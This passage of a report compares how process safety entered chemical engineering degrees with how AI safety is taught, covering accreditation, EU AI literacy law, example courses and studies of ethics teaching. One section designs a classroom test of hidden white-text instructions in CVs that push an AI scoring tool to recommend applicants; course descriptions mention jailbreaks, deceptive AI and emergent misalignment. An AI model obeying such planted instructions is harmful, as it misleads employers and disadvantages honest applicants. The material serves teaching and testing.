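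That finding about degrees in general is a better reason to change the curriculum than the owners' inexperience, because two people are little evidence of how a whole profession learns. Neither finding shows that a lecture on runaway reactions would have prevented the explosion.

The CSB's final report, published on 15 September 2009, recommended that AIChE and ABET work together to "add reactive hazard awareness to baccalaureate chemical engineering curricula requirements", according to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories Inc. Reactive Chemical Explosion*. It also asked AIChE to tell its student members about a certificate in process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants). The CSB can't issue fines, and AIChE and ABET could have ignored both requests.

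Instead, AIChE proposed new wording, and ABET approved it in October 2011. Under the new criterion, students had to learn to apply science to the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". *Student Handbook for Process Safety* says this took effect in autumn 2012, nearly five years after the explosion, and covers all accredited chemical engineering degrees. *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* dates the change to 2010, but this is probably a mistake, because the CSB also gives 2011.

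The CSB praised AIChE for going further than it had asked, since the clause covers all process hazards and not only reactive ones. But the clause is vaguer than the recommendation because it doesn't mention reactive hazards. A department could spend its time on toxic leaks and say little about the kind of reaction that destroyed T2. The CSB also described the change as requiring "proficiency", but the criterion only covers what the curriculum must include. The clause is still in force, and the revision ABET put out for comment in 2025 keeps it.

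### Twenty-five years of preparation

Chemical engineers had begun preparing to teach safety long before the explosion. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people within days. The Center for Chemical Process Safety was founded the next year, and it later published a book of safety problems for undergraduates and distributed it free.

*The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) traces what followed. Daniel Crowl, a co-author of the paper, and Joseph Louvar published the first suitable undergraduate textbook. The Center then started a teaching programme called SAChE, which began with 37 member institutions, grew to more than 100 and developed 70 teaching modules. Lecturers could also attend workshops with talks by industry experts and tours of chemical plants.

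In February 2010, between the CSB's report and ABET's decision, SAChE recommended eight things that graduates should know or be able to do. These included using at least one formal method for finding hazards and applying "inherently safer design", which means removing a danger instead of adding equipment to contain it. For example, a plant with a smaller storage tank has less to leak. The list was only advice, but it gave departments a practical way to interpret a clause a few words long.

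Harding and colleagues suggest a federal workplace regulation, Process Safety Management, as another guide to what students need. It applies to companies that handle more than a certain amount of dangerous chemicals, and requires them to analyse hazards, train operators, investigate incidents and audit their own safety programmes at least every three years. A department could decide which of these duties a new graduate should understand. Harding and colleagues also suggest ways to fit the topics into existing courses, such as having students read the safety data sheets for chemicals they handle in the laboratory.

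### What chemical engineering departments taught afterwards

Several surveys asked departments in the US, and in 2023 also in Canada, whether they had a course devoted to process safety. The table uses figures that Ford and colleagues collected.

| Year | Departments | Had a required course (%) | Had an elective course (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21 | 24 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27 | 23 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37 | 9 |
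| 2023 | 95 | 44 | not given |

The share with a required course rose by ten points in the two years after the criterion took effect. The rise may be a response to the criterion, but with so few departments, it could easily be chance. The surveys also used different questions and probably reached different departments. *Modernizing Satisfaction of the ABET/Aiche Process Safety Criterion through an across-the-Curriculum Approach* (2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 23% of degrees had a dedicated class, so the 37% may be too high.

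Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 21% in 2006 to 44% in 2023. Self-selection could explain some of it, because members of the 2023 survey team emailed people they knew to ask for replies, and departments that take safety seriously may have been more willing to answer. The criterion probably contributed, and the textbooks, the workshops and the memory of T2 may have too. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare chemical engineering with a similar subject that had no new rule, which none of these surveys did.

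Many departments met the criterion without adding a course. In 2023, 46% taught process safety only within other courses, 22% only in a required course, and 22% did both. The topic came up most often in courses on reactions, process control and laboratory work, and in the final-year design project. In a 2022 survey, 97% of design courses covered process safety.

Courses don't always test students on the topics they cover. In a 2017 survey of laboratory courses, 45.9% covered how to identify safety, health and environmental issues, but only 11.5% assessed it directly. A reviewer who read only the course descriptions would think much better of the safety teaching than one who also read the exam papers.

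Ford and colleagues asked departments how well they expected students to master various safety skills. Departments that taught safety only within other courses expected fewer skills of their students, and at a lower level, than departments with a required safety course. This surprised the researchers, because a department can set the same standard either way.

One possible explanation is that different kinds of people filled in the survey in the two groups of departments. Where safety was spread across other courses, 12 of the 44 respondents described themselves as process safety instructors, compared with 36 of 42 in departments with a required course. People who don't teach safety may not know everything their colleagues expect of students. The answers also describe expectations, so they can't show what students learned.

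The criterion didn't solve the practical problems either. Among departments without a dedicated course, 24 respondents said it was difficult to fit safety into the degree, and one said the department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. A required course is usually three credits.

Departments that had a course struggled to find people to teach it. One respondent wrote that most students find the topic "boring" and that most lecturers are not eager to teach it. Others said their lecturers had little or no industry experience. According to Crowl, complaints about staffing had not changed since 1990, although there was far more teaching material by 2023. A university that had to add AI safety to its degrees could have the same trouble finding teachers.

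Practising engineers have also criticised their education. In 2021, 77% of the readers who answered a survey by an AIChE magazine felt they had not learned enough about process safety as undergraduates, and 40% said they had learned nothing about it. Some of these readers had graduated decades before ABET's rule, though, and the results didn't separate them from recent graduates. *Analysis of chemical engineering curriculum to improve process safety competency* (2022) looked at universities ranked in the world's top 300 and concluded that undergraduate degrees still paid too little attention to the subject. But many of those universities are outside the US, so the finding is weak evidence about the rule's effect.

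### What computing guidelines recommend

About once a decade, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish detailed guidelines for what a computer science degree should contain. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined them for the latest edition, CS2023, which came out in early 2024.

Amruth Kumar, a co-chair of the steering committee, said in an interview with Hurley (*Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics ‘unavoidable’ in computer science*) that the 2013 guidelines treated ethics as "a silo by itself", while those in the new edition are meant to include a unit on it in every area, such as databases and operating systems. A lecturer on databases would discuss privacy, for example, and a lecturer on computer graphics would discuss how to credit the artists whose images a program uses.

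Kumar wants to spread ethics across the degree because he thinks a company with 200 programmers is more likely to deal with a problem if all of them are thinking about it than if one ethics officer arrives after the product is finished. He wants ethics to be "unavoidable", but CS2023 is a set of recommendations that departments don't have to follow. His examples concern harms that AI and other software already cause, such as facial recognition that works badly on people who aren't white. Lecturers could teach all of them without discussing whether people might lose control of an AI system.

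CS2023 also recommends much more teaching about AI itself. The 2013 edition had no AI hours in its top tier of core material, according to *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era*, while the 2023 edition has substantial required coverage. "Required" here means that the guidelines include the material in the core, not that anyone enforces it.

It is too early to say how many departments follow the new guidelines. The Computing Research Association's survey covered 2023–24, the academic year in which CS2023 came out, and found that most departments had no compulsory AI course. Cowit and colleagues report that only 34% of departments offered more than two different undergraduate AI courses that year.

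Departments that relied on spreading process safety across a degree expected less of their students. A computing department that teaches safety this way might avoid the problem by setting specific goals for each course and testing students on them. *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum* describes how such planning helped bring process safety outcomes into eight core chemical engineering courses.

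### How the guidelines carry over to Singapore

CS2023 also influences discussions outside the US. The National University of Singapore and Google held two workshops on the future of computing degrees, and their white paper, *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education*, takes CS2023 as its starting point. The first workshop, in November 2025, brought together 30 lecturers and industry professionals from several continents. One group planned a strand on ethics, security and effects on society that would run through every year of the degree.

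In January 2026 a second workshop gathered the views of 60 students and recent graduates, about half of them from institutions in Singapore. The white paper goes beyond CS2023 by recommending that graduates be able to verify AI-written code, using methods of varying strictness. This is closer to safety engineering than most ethics teaching is, because students would have to show that a program does what they intended.

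The white paper is advice, not a national rule. It acknowledges that its participants chose to attend and were probably already interested in AI and education, and that its proposals have not been tested. A department that likes the proposals would still have to find the time and teachers for them.

### The legal duty to teach employees about AI

European Union law makes employers responsible for teaching people about AI. Article 4 of the AI Act covers organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them (deployers). The version passed in 2024, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf.

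The EU weakened this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty on organisations and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Parliament rejected this in March and proposed a duty to "support" literacy, which the final text follows closely.

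Under the amended article of the EU AI Act, organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the duty as supporting a "sufficient level" of literacy, but the amended article published by Germany's regulator doesn't contain the word "sufficient".

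That regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains the new duty in *AI literacy*. Organisations of any size in any sector have to comply, but they can choose the format and content of the training. They don't need certificates, a standard course or an AI officer, and regulators won't routinely check their plans in advance.

A company that uses AI to rank job applicants has to do something to help its recruiters understand the system, and a short online course might be enough. If a recruiter takes the course and still believes the ranking is always right, the company has not broken Article 4 for that reason alone. But the German regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the company's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. It therefore advises organisations to keep records of what they have done.

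The AI Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of AI's risks and the "possible harm it can cause", so training under Article 4 could cover anything from biased software to loss of control. But the article doesn't require employers to cover any particular risk.

The duty has little direct effect on degrees. A university that uses AI to sort applications has to support the AI literacy of its admissions staff, because they use the system on its behalf. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is not working for the university, so the article gives her no right to a lesson on AI risk. Employers might start to prefer graduates who already know about AI's hazards, but the duty is so light that they have little need to.

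### Why computing has weaker levers

Accreditation puts more pressure on civil engineering departments than on computing departments because of licensing. In the US, an accredited degree is the usual first step towards a licence as a professional engineer, so a civil engineering department that loses accreditation makes its graduates' careers harder. Programmers don't need a licence to write software for a living, so graduates of a computer science department that gave up its accreditation could still get jobs as programmers.

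This difference appears in the criteria too. The table compares what ABET adds to its general criteria for four kinds of engineering degree.

| Degree | Safety or ethics topics | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | Risk, safety, and how to apply a code of ethics | Students must be able to explain licensing |
| Chemical | Hazards of processes | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity | Security against "risks and threats", with ethics and privacy "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
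| Electrical and computer | None | Not mentioned |

Software engineering's own criteria require lecturers who teach core topics to understand professional practice. The criteria for civil engineering are more specific, and require lecturers who teach design to have either a licence or suitable education and design experience.

The chemical row suggests that a safety requirement can work without much help from licensing. ABET's criteria for chemical engineering don't mention licences, yet the field got a safety clause and many departments now have a required course. But chemical engineering had other advantages. An independent agency had investigated a fatal accident and traced part of the problem to degree programmes. One professional society led the work on the criteria, and teaching materials already existed. Chemical companies also had detailed legal duties, which gave them a reason to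 want graduates who understood hazards.

AI has only some of these. Teaching materials exist, but safety researchers still disagree about what the field includes, and a runaway chemical reaction is easier to demonstrate than loss of control of an AI. Article 4 is also much less specific about employers' duties than the regulation for chemical plants, so it can't serve as a syllabus in the same way.

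Even a binding treaty may not affect what biology students are taught. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires its member states to ban biological weapons and prevent people on their territory from making them. Each state decides how to do this, and the treaty does not specify what biology degrees should contain. A country can therefore formally meet its obligations while a student learns to modify viruses without hearing about the treaty. Chemical engineering students are less likely to miss safety teaching, because a department that wants to keep its accreditation has to show reviewers where it teaches hazards.

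ABET could add a short clause, like the one for chemical engineering, to its criteria for electrical and computer engineering, perhaps requiring students to learn about the hazards of the systems they design. "Hazards" is a broad word, so departments could meet the requirement by teaching about faulty sensors, misuse or loss of control. Supporters who wanted all three would need more specific wording, which would probably face more resistance. The clause would apply only to accredited engineering degrees. ABET has separate criteria for computing degrees, so a computer science student could still graduate without learning any of this.

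## What AI safety courses teach and how common they are

ABET doesn't require degrees to cover AI safety, so what American students learn about it depends mostly on what their departments choose to offer. Researchers have counted US degrees in AI fairly well, but courses on AI safety are harder to count, partly because many don't have "safety" in the title.

### Ethics requirements in AI degrees

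For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American institutions that together produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. In April 2026, these institutions' computing departments offered 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors. The search had found 62 majors at the end of January, but part of the increase may come from better searching.

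Of the 66 majors whose full requirements were online, 25 (37.9%) required a course on ethical or responsible AI. Of the 87 such minors, 21 (24.1%) did. For comparison, 77% of the majors required a course on machine learning.

These figures don't show how many degrees require AI safety, because Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 types and safety wasn't one of them. A compulsory course on alignment could have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous", and a compulsory ethics course may cover only privacy and bias.

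Even if every AI major required a safety course, few students would take it. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that counted only 104 graduates with bachelor's degrees in AI in 2023. The number has probably grown a lot since, but most computing students are still pursuing other degrees.

AI degrees also differ greatly. Some have only a handful of new courses that set them apart from a computer science degree, according to The Star's *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?* (2026). *AI Degrees on the Rise* reports that Drake University in Iowa has an AI degree for humanities and business students that requires only two maths classes.

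### Why safety courses are hard to count

There doesn't seem to be a full count of courses on AI safety. Tan and colleagues, who taught the Japanese elective described earlier, compared nine examples of courses and seminars. They rated each on whether students practise technical safety work, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon got a "yes", while the three Japanese entries, which were mostly about ethics, got "limited" or "varies".

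Tan and colleagues conclude that Japan has too few courses that combine AI skills with safety testing. They may be right, but nine hand-picked examples aren't enough to prove it, and they acknowledge this by calling their survey illustrative. Their ratings aren't entirely consistent. They rate Princeton's seminar "limited" but describe its students replicating and extending safety research in code.

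A search of university catalogues for "AI safety" would find more courses but would still give a poor count:

- It would miss courses with other names, such as the one on AI alignment in UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) or the one in *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026* (2026).
- It could count one course several times. Stanford lists a single course on AI governance under five numbers in law, computer science, communication and political science.
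- It would treat very different amounts of teaching as equal. University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) describes a master's course with weekly lectures and exercises for a whole semester, while Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) describes one that lasted five days.
- It would miss safety lessons inside other courses, such as a week on security in a machine-learning class.

Courses for people outside computing also make safety courses hard to count. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) compares several AI literacy courses and finds that students learn about AI systems but don't build, probe or evaluate them. One of these courses is meant to produce "safe, effective, and informed users", and it would count as a safety course only under a broad definition.

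### Seven Wednesday mornings in Japan

Tan and colleagues taught their course on Wednesdays from 9:00 to 12:30. It was mainly for master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, but exchange students, including undergraduates, could also join. Some of the 35 students knew very little machine learning when they started. The course had no programming exercises.

| Week | Topics | Students' work |
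|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic machine learning | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and early generative models | Group discussion of how training works and goes wrong |
| 3 | How to build a transformer (guest talk); overview of alignment | Preparing midterm slides |
| 4 | Agent foundations and corrigibility (guest talk) | Midterm presentations |
| 5 | Outer and inner alignment | Group discussion of ways to steer a model |
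| 6 | Evaluation tools, governance and AGI; agent safety (guest talk) | Preparing the final project |
| 7 | Questions from the whole class | Final presentations and reports |

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Outer alignment means that the objective the designers chose matches what they want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. The agent that kept going to the coin's old location is a failure of inner alignment, because its designers had rewarded it for reaching the coin.

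The students spent about two of the seven weeks on machine learning before they reached alignment. A typical morning had 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of group work on a topic, and half an hour for the groups to present their ideas and question one another.

Attendance counted for 20% of the mark, the midterm presentation for 30% and the final project for 50%. Students needed more than 60% to pass, so they could not pass without a final project.

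At the end, 19 of the 35 students answered a voluntary survey. Sixteen of them said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they hadn't achieved it at all. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46%, if none of the students who skipped the survey had achieved the aim, to 91%, if all of them had.

The survey also measured only what students thought they had learned. Tan and colleagues didn't test them before and after the course or have anyone mark the projects without knowing who wrote them, and they accept that the results can't show what effect the course had. One of the seven groups later turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, but that doesn't show how much the other groups learned.

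Some students wanted coding, or at least short demonstrations of a model failing, and some wanted fewer guest talks. Tan and colleagues plan to add demonstrations lasting five to eight minutes, and short videos with a quiz for students new to machine learning.

### A graduate course at Harvard

Harvard's first AI safety course began at roughly the level the Japanese course had reached by its end. According to the syllabus, *CS 2881R* (2025), students needed to be comfortable with proofs and probability and able to train a basic neural network. Boaz Barak taught the course in autumn 2025 in 13 weekly classes of two and three-quarter hours. Topics included prompts that get round a model's safety rules, AI systems that deceive their supervisors, AI that improves itself, AI's effects on jobs, and its military uses.

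Applicants first had to replicate a version of a published experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on other tasks too. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he had to limit enrollment to keep discussions effective and because computing power was limited. The head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. Harvard (2025) counted 65 students in its official course evaluation.

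Students had to complete a research task to apply, so they are unlikely to be typical of their year. In a post written with Siwek and Wang, two other students on the course, Jay Chooi mentions already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. In the evaluation, 14 students said the course met a departmental requirement, but they could probably have met it with a different course.

For the midterm, groups recreated a result from one of five papers and changed something, such as the model or the prompts. The final project was a five-to-ten-page research paper and a poster. One group, described in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated lists of numbers. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 in computing costs per final project, though most groups spent much less.

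Of the 35 students who gave an overall rating, 23 called the course excellent. Students were less happy with the feedback on their work, rating it 3.59 out of 5, slightly below the department's average. One student complained that the course treated the AI industry's safety research "as gospel" and that publishing recordings of the classes discouraged controversial discussion. But 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about it said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics.

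Barak also works for OpenAI, which he disclosed in the syllabus as a possible conflict of interest. He invited speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent safety organisations. Most of the guests worked on AI safety or for AI companies, so students may not have heard from anyone who thinks the whole field is misguided.

### A free course outside universities

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, runs free online courses on AI safety and related subjects. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course that people can take over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours on a video call with about eight others and an expert.

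Applicants to BlueDot's Technical AI Safety Course need to know the basics of how language models learn, and BlueDot says its two-hour introductory course is enough preparation. This makes the technical course much easier to enter than Harvard's. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account of taking it, lists topics such as training safer models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and limiting harm.

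BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, while an older page gives 5,000. It is unclear in both cases whether "trained" means that people finished a course. The larger figure would mean that BlueDot has reached far more people than any single university course, but it covers all of BlueDot's subjects, including biosecurity.

BlueDot describes itself as a "talent pipeline". It looks for promising participants, introduces them to employers and gives some of them grants. This suits a charity that wants more people to work on AI safety, but a university that requires a course has to serve students who will never want such a job.

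### A separate course, embedded teaching or a short module

A university can teach safety in a dedicated course, spread it across ordinary technical courses, or add a self-contained module that lasts between an hour and a few days.

| Form | Whom it reaches | Staff it needs | What probably goes first when time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate course | Mostly volunteers, unless it is compulsory | A specialist, and assistants if students do projects | Some topics and exercises |
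| Embedded teaching | Everyone who takes the ordinary courses | Many lecturers who each know some safety | Safety examples that aren't in the exam |
| Short module | Everyone in the class that includes it | One prepared lecturer or a visitor | Practical work |

**Separate courses** can cover the subject in the most depth, but they need a lot of staff time. Barak's course had four teaching fellows for 65 students, and the head teaching assistant thinks it depended on staff willing to work long hours. Open Philanthropy expected to pay a mid-career academic about $30,000–50,000 to develop a course through its *Course Development Grants*, an older programme that wasn't limited to AI safety.

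Even a full course on AI safety can run out of time. When a group exercise overran at Harvard in September 2025, boazbarak postponed a student experiment, skipped some material and planned to move catastrophic risks to a class three weeks later. Running out of time was harder to avoid because the course also had to cover economics, policy and several areas of technical research.

The head teaching assistant doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. A compulsory course couldn't count on having such students, so it would need clearer instructions and firmer marking rules, which some of the students who chose Harvard's course also wanted.

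From autumn 2026, all new computer science students at the University of Victoria in Canada have to take a separate first-year course on ethics, though not on AI safety, according to the university's *Teaching tomorrow*. The department saw that other universities often spread ethics across their courses, but it wanted students to learn the concepts and vocabulary before the harder technical material. However, first-year students can't yet do much of the technical work, so later courses still need to return to the subject.

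**Embedded teaching**, which covers safety within other courses, reaches students who would never choose a safety course. Students can also study a problem where it arises, for example by learning about attacks on image classifiers just after building one. But many lecturers have to learn enough about safety to teach it, and a university needs suitable courses to include it in. Cowit and colleagues report that 61% of the departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey said their institution should offer more AI courses or sections.

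A lecturer who falls behind will probably drop whatever isn't in the exam. Few of the chemical engineering laboratory courses described earlier assessed safety directly. Putting a safety question in the exam would give lecturers a reason to keep the safety material.

Short modules can reach many students with little class time. Each one-hour module for Michigan's circuits course can reach more than 700 students a year, which amounts to about 700 student-hours of teaching. The whole Japanese course provided roughly 860, with 35 students taught for 24.5 hours each. A student might learn to recognise a failure in one hour, but the longer course also gives them time to design a test for it.

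Shorter courses may leave out project work. An earlier BlueDot course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at about five hours a week. BlueDot's current technical course takes half as long and has no big project. Participants who want one can apply for a separate course with 25 hours of project work, described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, but they need to be comfortable with coding.

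MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigns no work outside its eight weekly meetings. This makes the course easy to join but leaves little time for experiments.

### An exercise on hidden instructions

For the midterm in Japan, each group chose a failure, sketched a way to test for it and suggested one or two remedies. The students only had to plan the test, but a small one is easy to carry out. For example, four students with access to an AI tool that scores CVs out of 100 could test whether applicants can raise their scores by adding a line that tells the tool to recommend them, in white text that a human reader wouldn't see.

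The students collect 60 CVs and score each one three times, twice unchanged and once with the hidden line. They need two unchanged scores because the tool may give the same CV a 71 one time and a 76 the next. They agree beforehand that the trick has worked on a CV if the hidden line raises its score more than ten points above both unchanged scores.

If the trick fails in all 60 attempts, the students can rule out success rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A trick with a true success rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^60 chance of failing in all 60 independent attempts, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The tool could still be unsafe, because at a rate just under 5%, nearly 100 out of 2,000 applicants who tried the trick would succeed.

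Their report should also explain the test's limits. They tried only one hidden instruction, while a determined applicant might try dozens. The company may change the model next month. Even if the tool resisted every hidden instruction, it could still be unfair to older applicants.

If the trick works, the students could suggest deleting invisible text before the tool reads a CV, then run the test again. They could get full marks whether or not the trick works, because Tan and colleagues grade final projects on criteria such as how clear the risk analysis is and whether the test suits the risk. A group therefore has no reason to exaggerate what it found.

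The exercise requires 180 scores and no programming, so it would suit a short module or students who are new to machine learning. More advanced students could replicate a published result instead. The head teaching assistant at Harvard likes asking students to recreate a paper's main figure, because this takes real work but is easy to check. Students in Princeton's *COS 598A* practise judging evidence by writing at least four short responses to papers that cover each paper's strengths and limitations.

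### Keeping up during a term

One of Barak's students noted that he sometimes assigned papers published that same week. This kept the course current but made it harder to plan for. Students complained that some readings arrived late in the week, and one said requirements or deadlines often changed with less than a week's notice.

Stanford (2024) let lecturers in its undergraduate AI safety course change the readings during the term with at least 14 days' notice. This is fairer to students who plan their work, but it can be too slow for readings on recent events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before Tübingen's summer course ended. Under Stanford's rule, the lecturers in Tübingen could have discussed the attack in class but not assigned any reading on it.

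Exercises can be easier to update than readings. Harvard's students could check whether a published result also held for a different model, and a lecturer can set the same task again whenever a new model comes out. Similarly, if the company updates its tool halfway through the term, students can repeat the CV test and compare the results.

New models also change how much work an exercise takes. Harvard encouraged students to use generative AI and expected more ambitious projects. Students who recreated a figure had to add something new, so that they couldn't simply run a coding agent on the original code. The head teaching assistant still thinks that AI tools may eventually make the exercise too easy.

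Degree requirements change much more slowly than readings or exercises. The University of Victoria began redesigning its degree in early 2023, and the first students on the new version started in autumn 2026. If the requirements had named particular chatbots or attacks, many would have been out of date by then. The department first decided what graduates should be able to do and then designed courses around that, so lecturers can change their examples without rewriting the degree.

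## What safety and ethics teaching changes in students

A student can learn how white text hidden in a CV misleads an AI tool and still never check whether a tool has this weakness. Whether a course has worked therefore depends on which change its lecturers wanted. The table distinguishes four possible changes, using the example of Amira, an invented student who later works for a company that makes recruitment software.

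| Outcome | What it would mean for Amira | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She can explain how hidden text misleads the tool | Questions with right and wrong answers |
| Attitude | She thinks companies ought to test for it | Ratings of how far she agrees with a statement |
| Skill | She finds a weakness in a tool she has never seen | A practical task that someone else marks |
| Later conduct | She tests her company's tool although nobody asked her to | Records of what she does |

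Researchers rarely test students' skill and hardly ever look at their later behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) point out in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* that a 2017 review of ethics teaching in the sciences did not try to assess behaviour. Almost all the studies it covered had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards.

### Knowledge and moral reasoning

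*Influences on U.S. undergraduate engineering students' perceptions of ethics and social responsibility* (Howland, Claussen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of engineering students at four US universities. The students completed several attitude scales and answered eight questions with right and wrong answers. Five of these questions resembled those on a professional engineering exam, and three asked what to do in a typical dilemma. The researchers compared students' answers in their first and eighth semesters, and also asked about 17 kinds of experience, such as internships, volunteering and formal ethics instruction.

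On most measures, students who had a given experience changed about as much as students who hadn't. Howland and colleagues suspect that students choose experiences that fit their existing views. However, "formal ethics instruction" could mean anything from a workshop to a full course, and grouping these together could hide the effect of a good course. Only 226 of the 757 students who answered the first survey answered all three, and they may have been more interested in ethics than the rest.

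Studies of whether ethics teaching improves moral reasoning have had mixed results. Howland and colleagues cite one in which engineering students' scores on a standard test improved after a course on ethical and social issues. In another study they cite, neither a brief module nor a full-semester course made a difference. In a third, scores rose after students watched and discussed a case study. A longer course evidently does not guarantee better reasoning. None of these tests measure whether a student can find a fault in an AI system.

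### Attitudes after a module on AI policy

In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) tested three 75-minute lectures in a graduate course that meets their computing department's ethics requirement. The students came from across the department, so they were less likely than students in an elective to already have a special interest in AI ethics. The lectures covered power and technology, biased algorithms, and AI regulation. Students also did a group assignment on the limits of AI models' safety rules.

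The survey had 44 responses before the module and 30 after it. Students rated 14 statements both times, and six average ratings changed by a statistically significant amount.

| Statement | Before (out of 5) | After (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| The government regulates AI adequately | 2.41 | 2.67 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect users | 3.82 | 4.23 |
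| Government and companies should do more to protect society | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| I follow, or will follow, news about regulation | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| I can discuss AI regulation in depth with friends | 3.50 | 3.80 |

Students' worry about future AI didn't clearly change, and neither did their confidence that they could apply ethical principles to their own work. Weichert and colleagues conclude that a short module doesn't easily change students' basic attitudes.

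Even the six changes are uncertain. The statistical test treated the average from the first survey as exact, although it came from only 44 people. After a rough correction that treats the two surveys as separate samples, only the changes in the two statements about doing more to protect people are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The largest change, in following the news, may come partly from wording, because the results give the statement as "I tend to follow/will follow", and it is easier to say that you will follow the news than that you already do.

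If the 30 later respondents were all among the original 44, the whole rise in worry about current AI could also have come from 14 less worried students not answering again. Those 14 would only have needed an average rating of about 2.7 in the first survey. The module had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed without it.

### Harvard's embedded ethics programme

Harvard's well-known Embedded EthiCS programme teaches ethics within ordinary computing courses. According to *Embedding ethics computer science curriculum*, an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), philosophy graduate students work with computing lecturers to find an ethical question that arises from the course material. They prepare a case study and assignments, and the two instructors teach the class together. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the programme has helped Stanford,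 the University of Toronto and others start their own.

There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation of what students learn from Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme or do differently because of it. *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article by Lattman in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that few students took the programme seriously. That is a journalist's impression, but it matches what critics of compulsory teaching expect, which is that students will treat it as box-ticking.

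*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023) found that values analysis modules in computer science courses at Northeastern University had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, but it also says that such modules have become popular faster than evidence for them has accumulated. According to Somerset's *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, researchers at Toronto asked students whether the modules there had met their goals, which included connecting ethics to the course and making students feel safe to share opinions. Answers about those two goals don't show whether students can spot an ethical problem in a new program.

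### Concern that falls during a degree

Comparing students only before and after a course assumes that they would not have changed without it, but engineering students might have. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) surveyed 245 engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. Students rated how important three things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5.

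| Important to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |
| Average of the three | 4.35 | 3.89 |

Students may have given lower ratings because they had learned what employers reward, even if they cared as much as before. But the importance they personally placed on improving society and helping others also fell, though by less. Cech's later study of 326 students, published as a journal article in 2014, followed them until 18 months after graduation. Concern for public welfare did not return among those who took engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*.

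Cech blames degree programmes that put little emphasis on ethics and social issues. Students who saw more emphasis on these in their first year tended to lose less interest in public welfare later. But the relationship was weak, and students judged the emphasis themselves, so those who cared about public welfare may have noticed such teaching more. Neither study included students in other subjects, who might also become less idealistic between 18 and 21.

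If the decline is real, a before-and-after survey could make a useful safety course look like a failure. Suppose students' concern normally falls by 0.4 points in a year, but by only 0.1 points if they take the course. The survey would show the 0.1-point fall but not the further 0.3-point fall that the course prevented.

### Judging what an AI agent may do

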